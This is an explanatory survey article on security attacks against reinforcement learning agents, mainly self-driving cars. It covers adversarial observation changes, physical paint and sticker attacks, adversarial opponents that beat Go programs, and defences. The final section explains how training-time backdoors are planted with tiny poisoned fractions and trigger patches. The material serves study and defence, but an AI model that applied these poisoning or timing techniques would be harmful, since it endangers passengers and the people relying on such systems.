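# Attacker goals against reinforcement learning agents: integrity, availability and privacy violations

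## What is being attacked, and the three kinds of security violation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent tries out actions and receives a number after each one that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that lead to high numbers. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot arms, intrusion detection and self-driving cars, and some of these uses give other people a reason to interfere. Attackers can tamper with the agent's rewards while it learns or feed it false sensor readings once it is at work, and some can achieve their goals just by watching it.

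Security researchers classify attacks on reinforcement learning agents by the security property the attacker violates. An integrity violation makes the agent take actions its designer did not intend. An availability violation prevents the agent from doing its legitimate job, or from doing it in time. A privacy violation gives the attacker restricted information about the agent, its reward or its training data. This classification helps define a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The threat model must specify the attacker's goal because a safeguard that keeps a self-driving car in its lane does not stop a competitor from copying its driving behaviour by watching it from the pavement.

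### The agent, its policy and its return

*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent receives an observation and a reward and takes an action. The environment changes in response and returns the next observation and reward.

The state of an environment is its condition at a given moment. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) uses a car in traffic as its main example, where the state includes the positions of the other cars and the colour of the traffic lights. The agent usually has only observations of the state, which come from its sensors and may be imprecise or incomplete. The state and the observations are different targets for an attacker. Painting a false line on the road changes the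 environment, and human drivers will see the paint too, whereas altering the camera signal changes only what reaches the agent, and a bystander sees nothing wrong.

Much of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent observes the full state. On a real road the agent's observations are only partial, so it does better to keep a running summary of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, includes this summary in its basic definition of an agent, which updates an internal state with every new observation and passes that state to its policy. One false observation can therefore keep influencing the agent's choices after accurate readings resume.

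The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network. A driving policy, for example, might stop the car whenever it observes a red light at a crossing. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as the sequence of states, actions and rewards at each step. The agent learns from trajectories. Onlookers can also see parts of them, such as where a car is and what it does there.

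Reward measures a single step. The car might gain some for getting closer to its destination and lose some for hitting the guardrail. But an action that pays now can lead to a crash later, so the quantity the agent should make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full now, as 0.9 one step later and as about 0.35 ten steps later. Environments usually involve chance, so the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with the correct Q-function for the best policy can act optimally by picking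 the action with the highest value in each state.

During training, rewards change the policy, so an attacker who falsifies them can shape everything the agent later does. Once the agent is in use (also called "at deployment" or "at test time"), the policy normally stays fixed and the agent only turns observations into actions, so falsifying rewards achieves nothing.

How quickly corrupted training data takes effect depends on the learning method. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from experience just gathered by its current policy. An off-policy algorithm such as DQN (deep Q-network) also stores older experience and reuses it, so a single corrupted record may do harm several times. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment, so the main concern is anyone who can access that dataset.

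### A car in its lane

A toy example with four actions shows how these quantities behave under attack. A car is in its lane, and at each step it can keep going, stop, turn off or swerve. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Reward | What happens next | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +1 | The car stays in the lane | 10, if it keeps forever |
| Stop | 0 | The car stays in the lane | 0, if it stops at every step |
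| Turn | 0 | The car ends in a side street | 0, if it turns at once |
| Swerve | −10 | The car ends in a ditch | −10, if it swerves at once |

Keeping forever returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no other policy does as well. The side street and the ditch end the drive, so no rewards follow them.

The Q-values under the best policy show that some mistakes are much worse than others. Keep is worth 10. Stop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the car can drive on at the next step, so one needless stop lowers the return by only 1. One turn lowers it by 10 and one swerve by 20, since the car cannot recover from either. An attacker who can interfere only once and wants to do the most damage will force a swerve early, because a swerve after seven steps of normal driving leaves the total return slightly above zero.

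### Integrity, availability and privacy

Demontis and colleagues give an example of each violation. An attacker violates integrity by making the car steer the wrong way in a turn, and availability by altering the training data so that the agent cannot learn its task. Privacy is violated when the attacker obtains private information from the system, and the case they document is copying the agent's policy. These are working definitions, and the line between integrity and availability is thin. A car that steers into a ditch has taken a wrong action and can no longer drive. Other taxonomies draw the line elsewhere.

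In machine learning research, stealing a driving policy counts as a privacy violation even though it exposes no one's personal information. Computer security in general uses the term "confidentiality", but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, explains that researchers in the field have tended to use "privacy" as the umbrella term. It covers secrets of the model, such as its weights or architecture, as well as information about the records in its training data.

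Attacks can't all be measured by how far the return falls, because different kinds of violation can produce the same return. In the lane example, the return is 0 whether the car turns off at once or stands still forever. An attacker may have wanted the car in that side street, which would make turning off an integrity violation. A car that stands still is undamaged in its lane but of no use to anyone, which looks like an availability violation.

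The timing of an attack also makes the return harder to interpret. A car that keeps its lane for 22 steps and then turns off has a return of 10 × (1 − 0.9²²), or about 9.0, which is close to that of an undisturbed drive even though the car ends exactly where the attacker wanted it. The car that drives for seven steps and then lands in the ditch has a return of 0.43, which is higher than that of the car that stands safely still. An attacker who only watches and copies the policy leaves the return at 10.

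A tester therefore has to record the actions and the final state as well as the return, and has to look outside the car to detect a copied policy. Ending up in the side street is evidence that an attacker chose that street, but it isn't proof, because random noise on the camera might also send the car there.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

A goal is one part of a threat model, and it is easy to confuse with the other two. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates them in everyday terms: knowledge is what the attacker has access to or knows about, capability covers what the attacker can alter, and the goal is a third matter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, put the separation into a formula. The attacker solves

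maximise A(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

where D is the data the attacker starts from and Φ(D) is the set of altered versions within the attacker's power. θ stands for what the attacker knows about the system, and A is a score for success. Goal, capability and knowledge each have their own symbol, and a change in one leaves the others alone.

Biggio and Roli wrote this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, but it also applies to the lane example. Suppose an attacker can make small changes to the camera image but has no access to the network's weights. With the same access and knowledge, the attacker will try to steer the agent into the ditch if A is the negative of the return, or into the side street if A is the probability of ending there. In reinforcement learning, a change at one step also alters the states that follow, so the attacker may have to predict a whole sequence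 of them. Demontis and colleagues describe such sequential attacks as harder to carry out.

The formula also assumes that the attacker pursues a goal rationally, an assumption that *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) makes explicit. The goal can include keeping effort low, as in that paper's example of an attacker who wants to recover a particular person's biometric data from a recognition system with as few queries as possible.

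Demontis and colleagues divide attacker capabilities into changing something and only monitoring it. An attacker may change the environment, the state, the observations, the actions sent to the steering and brakes, or, during training, the rewards. Many driving systems are now a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. An attacker may not need to touch the reinforcement learning part of such a system, because corrupting perception corrupts the planning that depends on it.

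An attacker's knowledge of the target ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything including the weights, through partial or grey-box access, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because they give the worst case. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes pixels and what it is for, and has a fair idea of what its training data looked like. An attacker has similar knowledge of a self-driving car on a public road. Attackers with partial knowledge often train their own stand-in model, called a surrogate, develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on the real target.

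Research papers tend to treat an attacker's knowledge and capability as either present or absent, which *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* lists among its practical concerns. In a real threat model, it matters how many training records the attacker can change and how often.

Some reviews sort attacks by the component the attacker targets rather than by the attacker's goal. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has four classes, for attacks on the state, the action, the reward and the model itself. This is convenient for an engineer deciding which signal to protect, but it gives little idea of what the attacker wants to achieve. In the catalogue of attacks in Demontis and colleagues, attackers tampered with the reward for four different goals, including planting a hidden trigger and wrecking the training. Those who wanted the lowest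 possible return altered observations, states, actions or the environment.

### The grid of goals and times

Demontis and colleagues classify attacks by which of the three violations they aim for and when they take place. Their labels are easy to confuse ("target-state manipulation", "target manipulation" and "targeted poisoning" are three separate goals), so the grid below pairs their symbols with more descriptive names.

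| When the attacker acts | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test time | Target-state attack, reach(sᵀ); reward-minimising attack, min(R) | none | Policy extraction, steal(M) |
| Training time | Backdoor, learn(πᴮ); state-specific poisoning, learn(πₛᵀ) | Target-policy poisoning, learn(πᵀ); untargeted poisoning, learn(πᵁ) | none |

A target-state attack steers a trained agent into a state the attacker has chosen. For example, it could make a self-driving car turn into a dead end, and the car may drive well on the way there. A reward-minimising attack has no target state and instead makes the agent's return as low as possible, for instance by making the car swerve into the guardrail.

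Both training-time integrity attacks leave the agent's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so they are hard to detect by observing the agent. With a backdoor, the car drives correctly until a chosen signal appears, such as the survey's example of a yellow sticker on a stop sign. With state-specific poisoning, the car learns to leave roundabouts by the wrong exit, without any added signal, but drives well everywhere else.

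The two availability attacks corrupt the policy as a whole. In target-policy poisoning, the attacker chooses what the agent learns instead of its task. For example, the attacker might reward driving on the left in a country that drives on the right. Training may converge without visible trouble and produce an agent that consistently drives on the wrong side. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants only to keep the agent from learning its task, whatever it learns instead. One such attacker in the survey knows nothing about the learned policy and occasionally flips the sign of the reward when the environment reaches a chosen state.

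Policy extraction is the only attack in its cell. The attacker watches what the agent does and trains a copy to do the same, without changing any input.

Research is spread very unevenly across the cells. By a count of the rows in the survey's catalogue, 43 of 54 attacks violate integrity, ten violate availability and one violates privacy. Of the 43 integrity attacks, 27 are reward-minimising attacks at test time. The number of papers on each goal is a poor guide to its danger, because it mostly reflects what researchers have found convenient to test, and a falling return is easy to compute in a simulator.

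The scheme is older than its use for reinforcement learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004 work showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could fool a spam filter, and to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues that sorted attacks on learning systems by whether they happen at training or test time. Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote the driving survey, drew the same grid for classifiers, with the same two empty cells.

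The two empty cells are availability at test time and privacy at training time. An empty cell means that the survey cites no published attack of that kind on a reinforcement learning agent, which is not evidence that such an attack would fail. Vassilev and colleagues also discuss privacy attacks only on models already in use, but they mention cryptographic methods for keeping data and model parameters secret during training, which would be unnecessary if private information could not leak at that stage.

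The case is stronger for availability at test time, because such attacks are known outside reinforcement learning. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model compute for longer or use more power. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model queries. Demontis and colleagues report that attacks can slow down other machine learning systems, but that no one has demonstrated this against reinforcement learning. They consider such attacks especially critical for cars, which have to react in real time.

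Researchers have also neglected availability in agents other than driving agents. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews attacks on language-model systems that search the web and write up what they find. It counts only one study on availability and cost, 2.9% of the total. That study rated draining the victim's budget as the riskiest class of attack it examined.

An attacker could make the car in the lane stop at every step, even though training went well and the policy is intact. The car's return would be 0, and the grid has no entry for this attack.

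## Integrity: making a trained agent take an unsafe or unintended action

An attacker who cannot change a trained policy must alter its inputs, its output commands, or the environment the agent acts in. Published attacks differ most in the access the attacker needs, which ranges from being able to write numbers into the agent's software to being able to drive another car nearby.

### The two objectives

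Suppose the attacker can add a change δₜ to the observation at each step t. The agent then picks its action from the altered observation, while the true state stays as it was. A reward-minimising attack solves

minimise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] over δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, …, subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε

where E[…] is the expected value, ‖δₜ‖ is the size of the change at step t and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. A target-state attack keeps the limit and replaces the objective:

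maximise P(the state after H steps is sᵀ) over the same changes, subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε

Here sᵀ is the state the attacker has chosen. In the lane example, the two objectives lead to the same attack only if that state is the ditch.

In one variant, developed by Tretschk and colleagues (2018), the attacker steers the agent towards a different reward of the attacker's choosing, so the agent still performs competently but at the attacker's task. This account comes from *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), an updated version of the driving survey that covers work up to 2025.

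The attack is limited to changes of size ε because an attacker who could replace the whole image would succeed easily and probably get caught. What ε allows depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, but every pixel may change. The ℓ₁ norm limits the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. In a typical experiment, the agent sees four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ attacker may shift each number by up to 0.001. The matching ℓ₁ limit is 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28, which is enough to change 28 of those numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

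### Why timing matters

In the lane, a swerve that the attacker forces after t steps of normal driving returns

10 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ) − 10 × 0.9ᵗ = 10 − 20 × 0.9ᵗ

The first term is the reward the car has already earned and the second is the swerve. The result is −10 at t = 0, −1.8 at t = 5 and 7.6 at t = 20. For any single forced action, the loss is

γᵗ × (Q(s, best action) − Q(s, forced action))

so it depends on how early the action comes and on how much worse it is than the best one. The second factor can swamp everything else. An attacker who forces the car to stop at every step forever costs it 10 in total, while one immediate swerve costs it 20. Counting disturbed steps therefore gives a poor idea of the damage.

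Every step in the lane is like the one before, so the gap in value between the best and worst actions never changes, and only the discount gives the attacker a reason to strike early. In real driving, the gap varies. A twitch of the wheel does almost no harm in an empty car park but may be fatal beside a lorry, so an attacker with few chances to act will wait until the car is next to one.

Finding the best sequence of forced actions is itself a reinforcement learning problem, where the attacker is the agent and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Demontis and colleagues credit Russo and Proutiere with an attack of this kind, where the attacker learned by trial and error how to do the most harm.

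### Changed observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried out some of the first attacks on trained agents. The agents played four Atari games and had been trained with three algorithms: DQN, and the on-policy methods TRPO and A3C. The attack altered every image the agents saw, using the network's gradients to choose pixel changes that made the agent's preferred action less likely. In many cases, the attack cut the score by half or more with the perturbation limit ε set to only 0.001. DQN agents were the most easily disturbed. In one Pong example with an ℓ₁ limit, which caps the total change across all pixels, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

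An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 each level is about 0.004, and a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded. Huang and colleagues note that their altered images are identical to the originals in that format. An attacker would therefore have to make the change inside the software, after the camera's image had been converted to decimal numbers. The experiment shows how fragile these networks were, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker without access to the software could do.

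They also tested attackers who lacked the target's weights and developed their changes on a surrogate trained for the same game. These attacks did less damage, especially when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games. Such an attacker needs the training environment. Anyone can get an Atari game, but a carmaker's simulator may be harder to obtain.

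Huang and colleagues pushed the agent away from its preferred action without choosing what it would do instead. In the lane, that could produce a stop, which costs 1, as easily as a swerve, which costs 20. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pushed the agent towards its least preferred action, and only at selected moments. Their formal objective adds a switch bₜ for each step, 1 for attack and 0 for wait, and caps the number of attacks. With L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to set the switches, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb based on

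c(s) = (probability of the agent's most preferred action) − (probability of its least preferred action)

and attacked whenever c exceeded a threshold. For DQN agents, they first converted Q-values into probabilities. By that conversion, the lane's Q-values of 10, 9, 0 and −10 give a 73% probability of keeping and almost none of swerving, so c is about 0.73. In an empty car park where every action had the same value, c would be 0. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would strike in the lane and wait in the car park. The rule does not measure the stakes, though. Two actions worth 10 and 0 give a c of nearly 1, and so do two actions worth 1,000 and 0.

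In Pong, the agent strongly prefers one action just before the ball reaches the paddle and has hardly any preference when the ball is far away. Across five Atari games, attacking only when the preference was strong, on average 25% of the steps, did as much harm as attacking every step. The scores were undiscounted, so this efficiency came entirely from picking critical moments. A monitor that looks for constant interference would have less evidence of such an attack.

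The same paper contains the standard experiment on target-state attacks. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict future frames of the game, used it to plan a sequence of actions leading to the target, and altered the current image so that the agent would take the first of those actions. They then planned again from the new state, in case the agent had taken a different action. For targets up to 40 steps ahead, the agent ended close enough to the target to count as a success more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The other two, Seaquest and Chopper Command, contain several randomly moving enemies, which made the predictions less accurate, as busy traffic presumably would.

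These are old results on small networks, and later work has mostly relaxed the assumptions about access and computing time. According to Demontis and colleagues, Tekgul and colleagues argue that a practical attack cannot compute a new change for every state, because the state will have moved on before the computation ends. Tekgul and colleagues instead propose a universal perturbation, a single change prepared in advance that works across many states. In 2023, Zhang, Azad and colleagues attacked lane-changing agents as a black box, without using the network's gradients, in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*.

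Attacks on teams of agents have come to require even less access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tested one attacker that could see only the agents' observations and another that had no information at all. Both still had to be able to disturb what the agents perceived, which they did by making team members perceive their surroundings inconsistently. The attacks were effective across 22 environments. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) extended the question of timing to communication, using gradients to identify which message an attacker would do best to alter, to which agent and at which step.

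### Paint, stickers and interference

An attacker without access to the software can alter the scene in front of the camera. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on simulated roads to attack networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. The attacks were highly effective on right turns and less so on straight roads, and the researchers found them surprisingly easy to design. Demontis and colleagues class the work as a target-state attack in which the target is any position outside the lane.

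A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), produced lane violations and crashes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its partial explanation is that the network seems to have mistaken the painted lines for the kerb or barrier common in left turns, so it steered sharply left where it would otherwise have turned right. The lines are in plain view, so the attacker relies on passers-by not finding them suspicious rather than on a limit to pixel changes.

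Stickers work on a similar principle. Demontis and colleagues describe an experiment by Tanev and colleagues in which a robot that grasps objects by sight could not do its task when a printed patch was in view. An attacker can use a sticker without touching the sensor, which is an advantage over editing the image.

Attackers can also disturb the camera itself from a distance. *AD2*, published in 2026, covers blur from sound waves and image distortion from electromagnetic interference, along with a digital attack that adds ghost objects. In CARLA, the attacks cut the driving scores of two systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, by up to 99%. Transfuser learned by imitating a driver, so the result shows what interference can do to a camera-based driving network but doesn't measure how well a reward-trained agent would cope.

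### Changed commands

An attacker who can alter the commands sent to the steering and brakes does not need to mislead the policy. The agent chooses "keep" and the car swerves. The network's robustness to odd images does not help at that step. The agent can only try to recover at the next step, and in the lane example there is no next step after a swerve.

Researchers often compare other attacks with direct changes to an agent's commands. *Less is More* (2024), a study of attacks on driving agents, treats command changes as the ideal case that an attack on observations can hope to approach. In most of the scenarios, changing commands caused a collision every time. The paper's own attack disturbed only the observations and came surprisingly close, in most cases causing collisions more than 90% of the time within three disturbances.

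### An opponent that misleads the agent

An attacker can also be another participant in the victim's environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against fixed victims in two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. The attacker controlled only its own body. It trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victims, and it did not learn to play well. A goalkeeper, for instance, would collapse and wave its limbs, and the kicker would lose its balance or miss. The victim did much better against this opponent when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so the attack must have worked through what the victim saw. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) credits this work with introducing the adversarial policy, and notes that such an attacker needs no access to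 the victim's inputs or weights.

The same approach also beat Go programs that are far better than any human player, which suggests that the robots' failure was not just due to weak agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Their adversary would lose to a decent amateur. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo treats as safe and then fails to defend. The adversary could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, which an ordinary opponent can't do, but human experts learned to use the same trick unaided. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against.

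KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but all of them failed against new adversaries trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks still used versions of the ring. Go ought to be an easy case for defenders because it has fixed rules and perfect information, and the program was already superhuman.

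In cooperative settings, an attacker can instead exploit the fact that agents have learned to take one another's behaviour into account. In *Adversarial Minority Influence*, the attacker controls a single member of a team and leads the others into a collectively bad outcome. The 2025 journal version reports the first successful attack on real robot swarms, and results in the game StarCraft II and in simulated robot control. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) considers attackers who are neither opponents nor teammates, which is how most vehicles on a road relate to a self-driving car.

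### Attacks on driving agents

*Less is More* has the most useful numbers on collisions. Its attacker chooses when to strike as well as how, and the study compares this selective attack with changed commands, continuous disturbance and an untargeted attack that appears to be random. On the paper's measure of attack efficiency, the selective attack beat continuous disturbance by an average of 160% and the untargeted attack by 654%. All the attacks lowered the car's reward, mainly because a crash ends the drive and the car can earn no more. Only the attacks aimed at a collision also raised the car's average speed. A rise in speed before a crash could therefore be a sign of a deliberate attack, though a badly trained agent might well speed up too.

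Alzubaidi, Al-Sumaiti and Khonji (2025) attacked cooperative driving, in which vehicles share information and coordinate their movements. According to the survey by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker is a learning agent in the traffic that targets vehicles whose training is complete. It changes the environment through a series of dependent actions, without touching the victims' sensors. One attack drives the system towards unsafe states to maximise collisions, and the survey classes it as a target-state attack. The other minimises the vehicles' average speed by indirectly lowering their cumulative reward. The survey classes this one as reward-minimising, although slow traffic is arguably an availability problem. The survey does not give the size of either effect. A tester would need to monitor both collisions and traffic speed to be sure of detecting both attacks.

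An attack may also fail. In the earlier *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), the attacker drove the car in front and tried to make the following car hit it. In the first set of tests, a follower trained by imitation crashed, while one trained by reinforcement learning had no collisions. Both were more vulnerable in a second set, though the reinforcement learner was still the safer of the two. Attackers from separate training runs behaved quite differently and found different ways to cause a crash, so zero collisions against one attacker may only mean that this attacker didn't find the weakness.

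*UniAda* (2026) applies observation attacks to networks that map images to driving commands. It searches for a universal change to the images that pushes steering to the right and increases speed at the same time. The speed error averaged 19.6 km/h in one set of tests. In another, the attack's speed and steering errors exceeded those of the best of four earlier methods by 9.47 km/h and 0.85°. The tests used both simulated and real-world driving data, but the two models tested, CILRS and CILR, learn by imitation rather than reinforcement. The figures also measure only errors in the networks' output, and whether an extra 0.85° of steering puts a car off the road depends on how long the error lasts and what is beside the car.

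The collision and painted-line studies here all took place in simulation. Recorded real images, as in *UniAda*, are more realistic, but they don't change if an attack makes the car drift out of its lane. Demontis and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey had never been tried on an actual car, and that few studies accounted for sensor noise, weather or delay. Of the attacks described above, only the one on the robot swarm was carried out on physical machines that moved and reacted.

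### If the attacker can already edit the camera feed

An attacker who can rewrite a car's camera images might also be able to turn the wheel, and so have no need to fool the policy. This objection is largely right for the smallest changes in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which exist only inside the software. *Less is More* suggests that an attacker with that much access would change the agent's commands directly if possible, since doing so worked slightly better.

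The objection does not apply to an attacker who paints a line on the road or plays Go over the internet, because that attacker has no access to the machine and so cannot do anything more direct. KataGo's opponents made only legal moves, and a hostile driver in traffic needs only a car. Attacks with sound waves or electromagnetic interference are an intermediate case, because they affect the sensor without giving the attacker control of the computer.

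Another, narrower argument for treating sensor attacks as realistic is that a car's sensors and actuators connect to the computer separately, so an attacker may have reached only one of the connections. This is plausible, but it depends on the particular vehicle's wiring, so a threat model that relies on it should state which connection the attacker controls and how.

### Judging a claimed attack

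A halved Atari score, a steering error in degrees and a collision rate are all legitimate results, but only the collision rate describes harm a passenger would care about. Success rates for target-state attacks can overstate the attack's effect, because the agent may have been heading for the target anyway. Lin and colleagues generated their targets from random sequences of actions and counted an attack as successful if the final screen was similar enough to the target. The screen hardly changes in the first few steps of a game, so an undisturbed agent might also pass this test, but they do not report how often it would.

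The size of the change matters most in relation to what the attacker can physically do. Lin and colleagues limited the change to 0.007, nearly two brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so some of it could survive being saved to an image file. It would be much harder for the change to survive being captured by a real camera, at an angle and in the rain. Attacks that use paint or an opponent's behaviour are better judged by whether a bystander or a safety driver would react to them.

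An attack may depend on access to the network's weights, the training simulator, thousands of practice runs against the exact victim, or enough computing power to respond within a fraction of a second. An adversarial opponent needs no access to the victim's weights, but it usually trains against that same victim for millions of steps while those weights stay fixed. The owner of a Go program that anyone can download cannot prevent such training, but a car company might notice someone testing its fleet that many times.

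Finally, comparing an attack with random noise of the same size, applied at the same number of steps, shows how much of the damage is due to the attacker's skill. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) made this comparison early on. If noise does nearly as much harm, the agent is unreliable and will fail without any attacker. That may be a worse problem for its owner, but it isn't evidence of a security weakness. The 654% margin in *Less is More* is the kind of figure to look for.

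### Training against disturbance

The most common defence is to put the attacker into the training. The agent learns the policy that does best under the worst changes within the limit:

maximise over policies π [ minimise over changes δ, with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε, the expected return ]

In practice, engineers alternate between improving the attacker and improving the agent. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a driving agent this way, and it had fewer collisions and drove more efficiently than conventionally trained agents. They got better results from an adversary whose goals only partly opposed the agent's than from one whose goals were fully opposed, because the first adversary's disturbances were more meaningful. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness*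 (2021) used another car as the adversary, at a simulated T-junction with two victims. After the victims were retrained alongside it, they collided and steered off the road less often.

Recent work uses adversaries that plan ahead. Fan, Wei and Chang (2025) trained a driving agent against an attacker that coordinates its disturbances over several steps, and added a constraint to keep its policy from drifting under attack. The agent's success rate was at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) addressed disturbed observations among cooperating vehicles. Their method combines a risk estimate with constraints on the policy, and they tested it on vehicles crossing an intersection.

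The training takes a lot of computation, as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, but it happens before the car is on the road. Defences that inspect each observation while the agent is running can slow its reactions. One such detector, from a later paper by Lin and colleagues, predicts the next image from previous ones and checks whether the agent would act differently on the prediction than on the real camera image.

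Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Some related methods penalise the network during training for being sensitive to small input changes, and these guarantee a limit on how much reward the agent can lose while the changes stay within ε. The limit does not cover a painted line or a strange opponent, because neither is a small change to each pixel. Defences against those attacks are supported only by experiments, and the Go results show that testing a defence only against the attacks that prompted it can be misleading. A tester should train a new attacker against the finished agent and count the defence as successful only if that attacker also fails.

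Demontis and colleagues found no defence that anyone had tested on a real vehicle. They suggest this is partly because a suitable car easily costs more than $20,000.

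## Integrity: planting misbehaviour during training that appears only in chosen situations

An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a weakness in the agent instead of searching for one after training. A backdoor stays hidden until the attacker shows the agent a chosen signal, called the trigger. State-specific poisoning takes effect without a trigger, in an ordinary situation such as reaching a roundabout.

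### Two objectives for one policy

A backdoored policy has to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present and earn a normal return when it is absent. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, the first work to plant backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents, expressed this in terms of return. Let π be the policy that honest training would have produced and π′ the poisoned one. E is the normal environment, E′ is the same environment with the trigger in it, and R is the expected return. The attacker solves

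maximise R(π, E) − R(π′, E′), subject to |R(π, E) − R(π′, E)| < ε₁ and |R(π, E) − R(π, E′)| < ε₂

The first constraint keeps the poisoned agent's normal performance close to that of an honestly trained one. The second requires the trigger to be harmless to an honestly trained agent, which rules out obstructions such as mud on the camera that would impair either agent.

Lost return is a poor measure for an attacker who wants the agent to take a particular action. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the attack success rate, which is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. It reports the agent's normal return separately.

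### Backdoors and state-specific poisoning

Rathbun and colleagues require the triggered states to be ones the agent would not otherwise meet. State-specific poisoning instead corrupts states the agent meets anyway.

A backdoor triggered by a sticker can leave the normal return unchanged, whereas a car trained to fail at roundabouts loses some return on every route that includes one. The roundabout attack requires no access to the car or its surroundings after training, but the attacker can't choose when the car fails. A tester who drives through enough roundabouts will find that fault, while ordinary driving won't reveal the backdoor if the attacker hasn't yet put the sticker where the car can see it.

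In a traffic-control experiment by Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, the trigger was a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. This combination made the controlled car brake and cause a crash or a jam. It could arise by chance, but an attacker with a few cars could also produce it on purpose.

### How the agent learns the association

Kiourti and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to a few of the game images that the agent saw in training. On these images, the agent received the highest reward for taking the target action and the lowest for any other action. The low rewards matter because if every action earned a high reward when the patch was visible, the agent would learn to associate the patch with high reward but not which action to take.

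The experiments covered six Atari games. The targeted attacks altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), and the agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, poisoned agents lost a life after 20 to 26 states with the patch present, while a clean agent lasted 723 states. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted about as long as the clean one. The attack also worked when the attacker could change only states and rewards, not the agent's actions.

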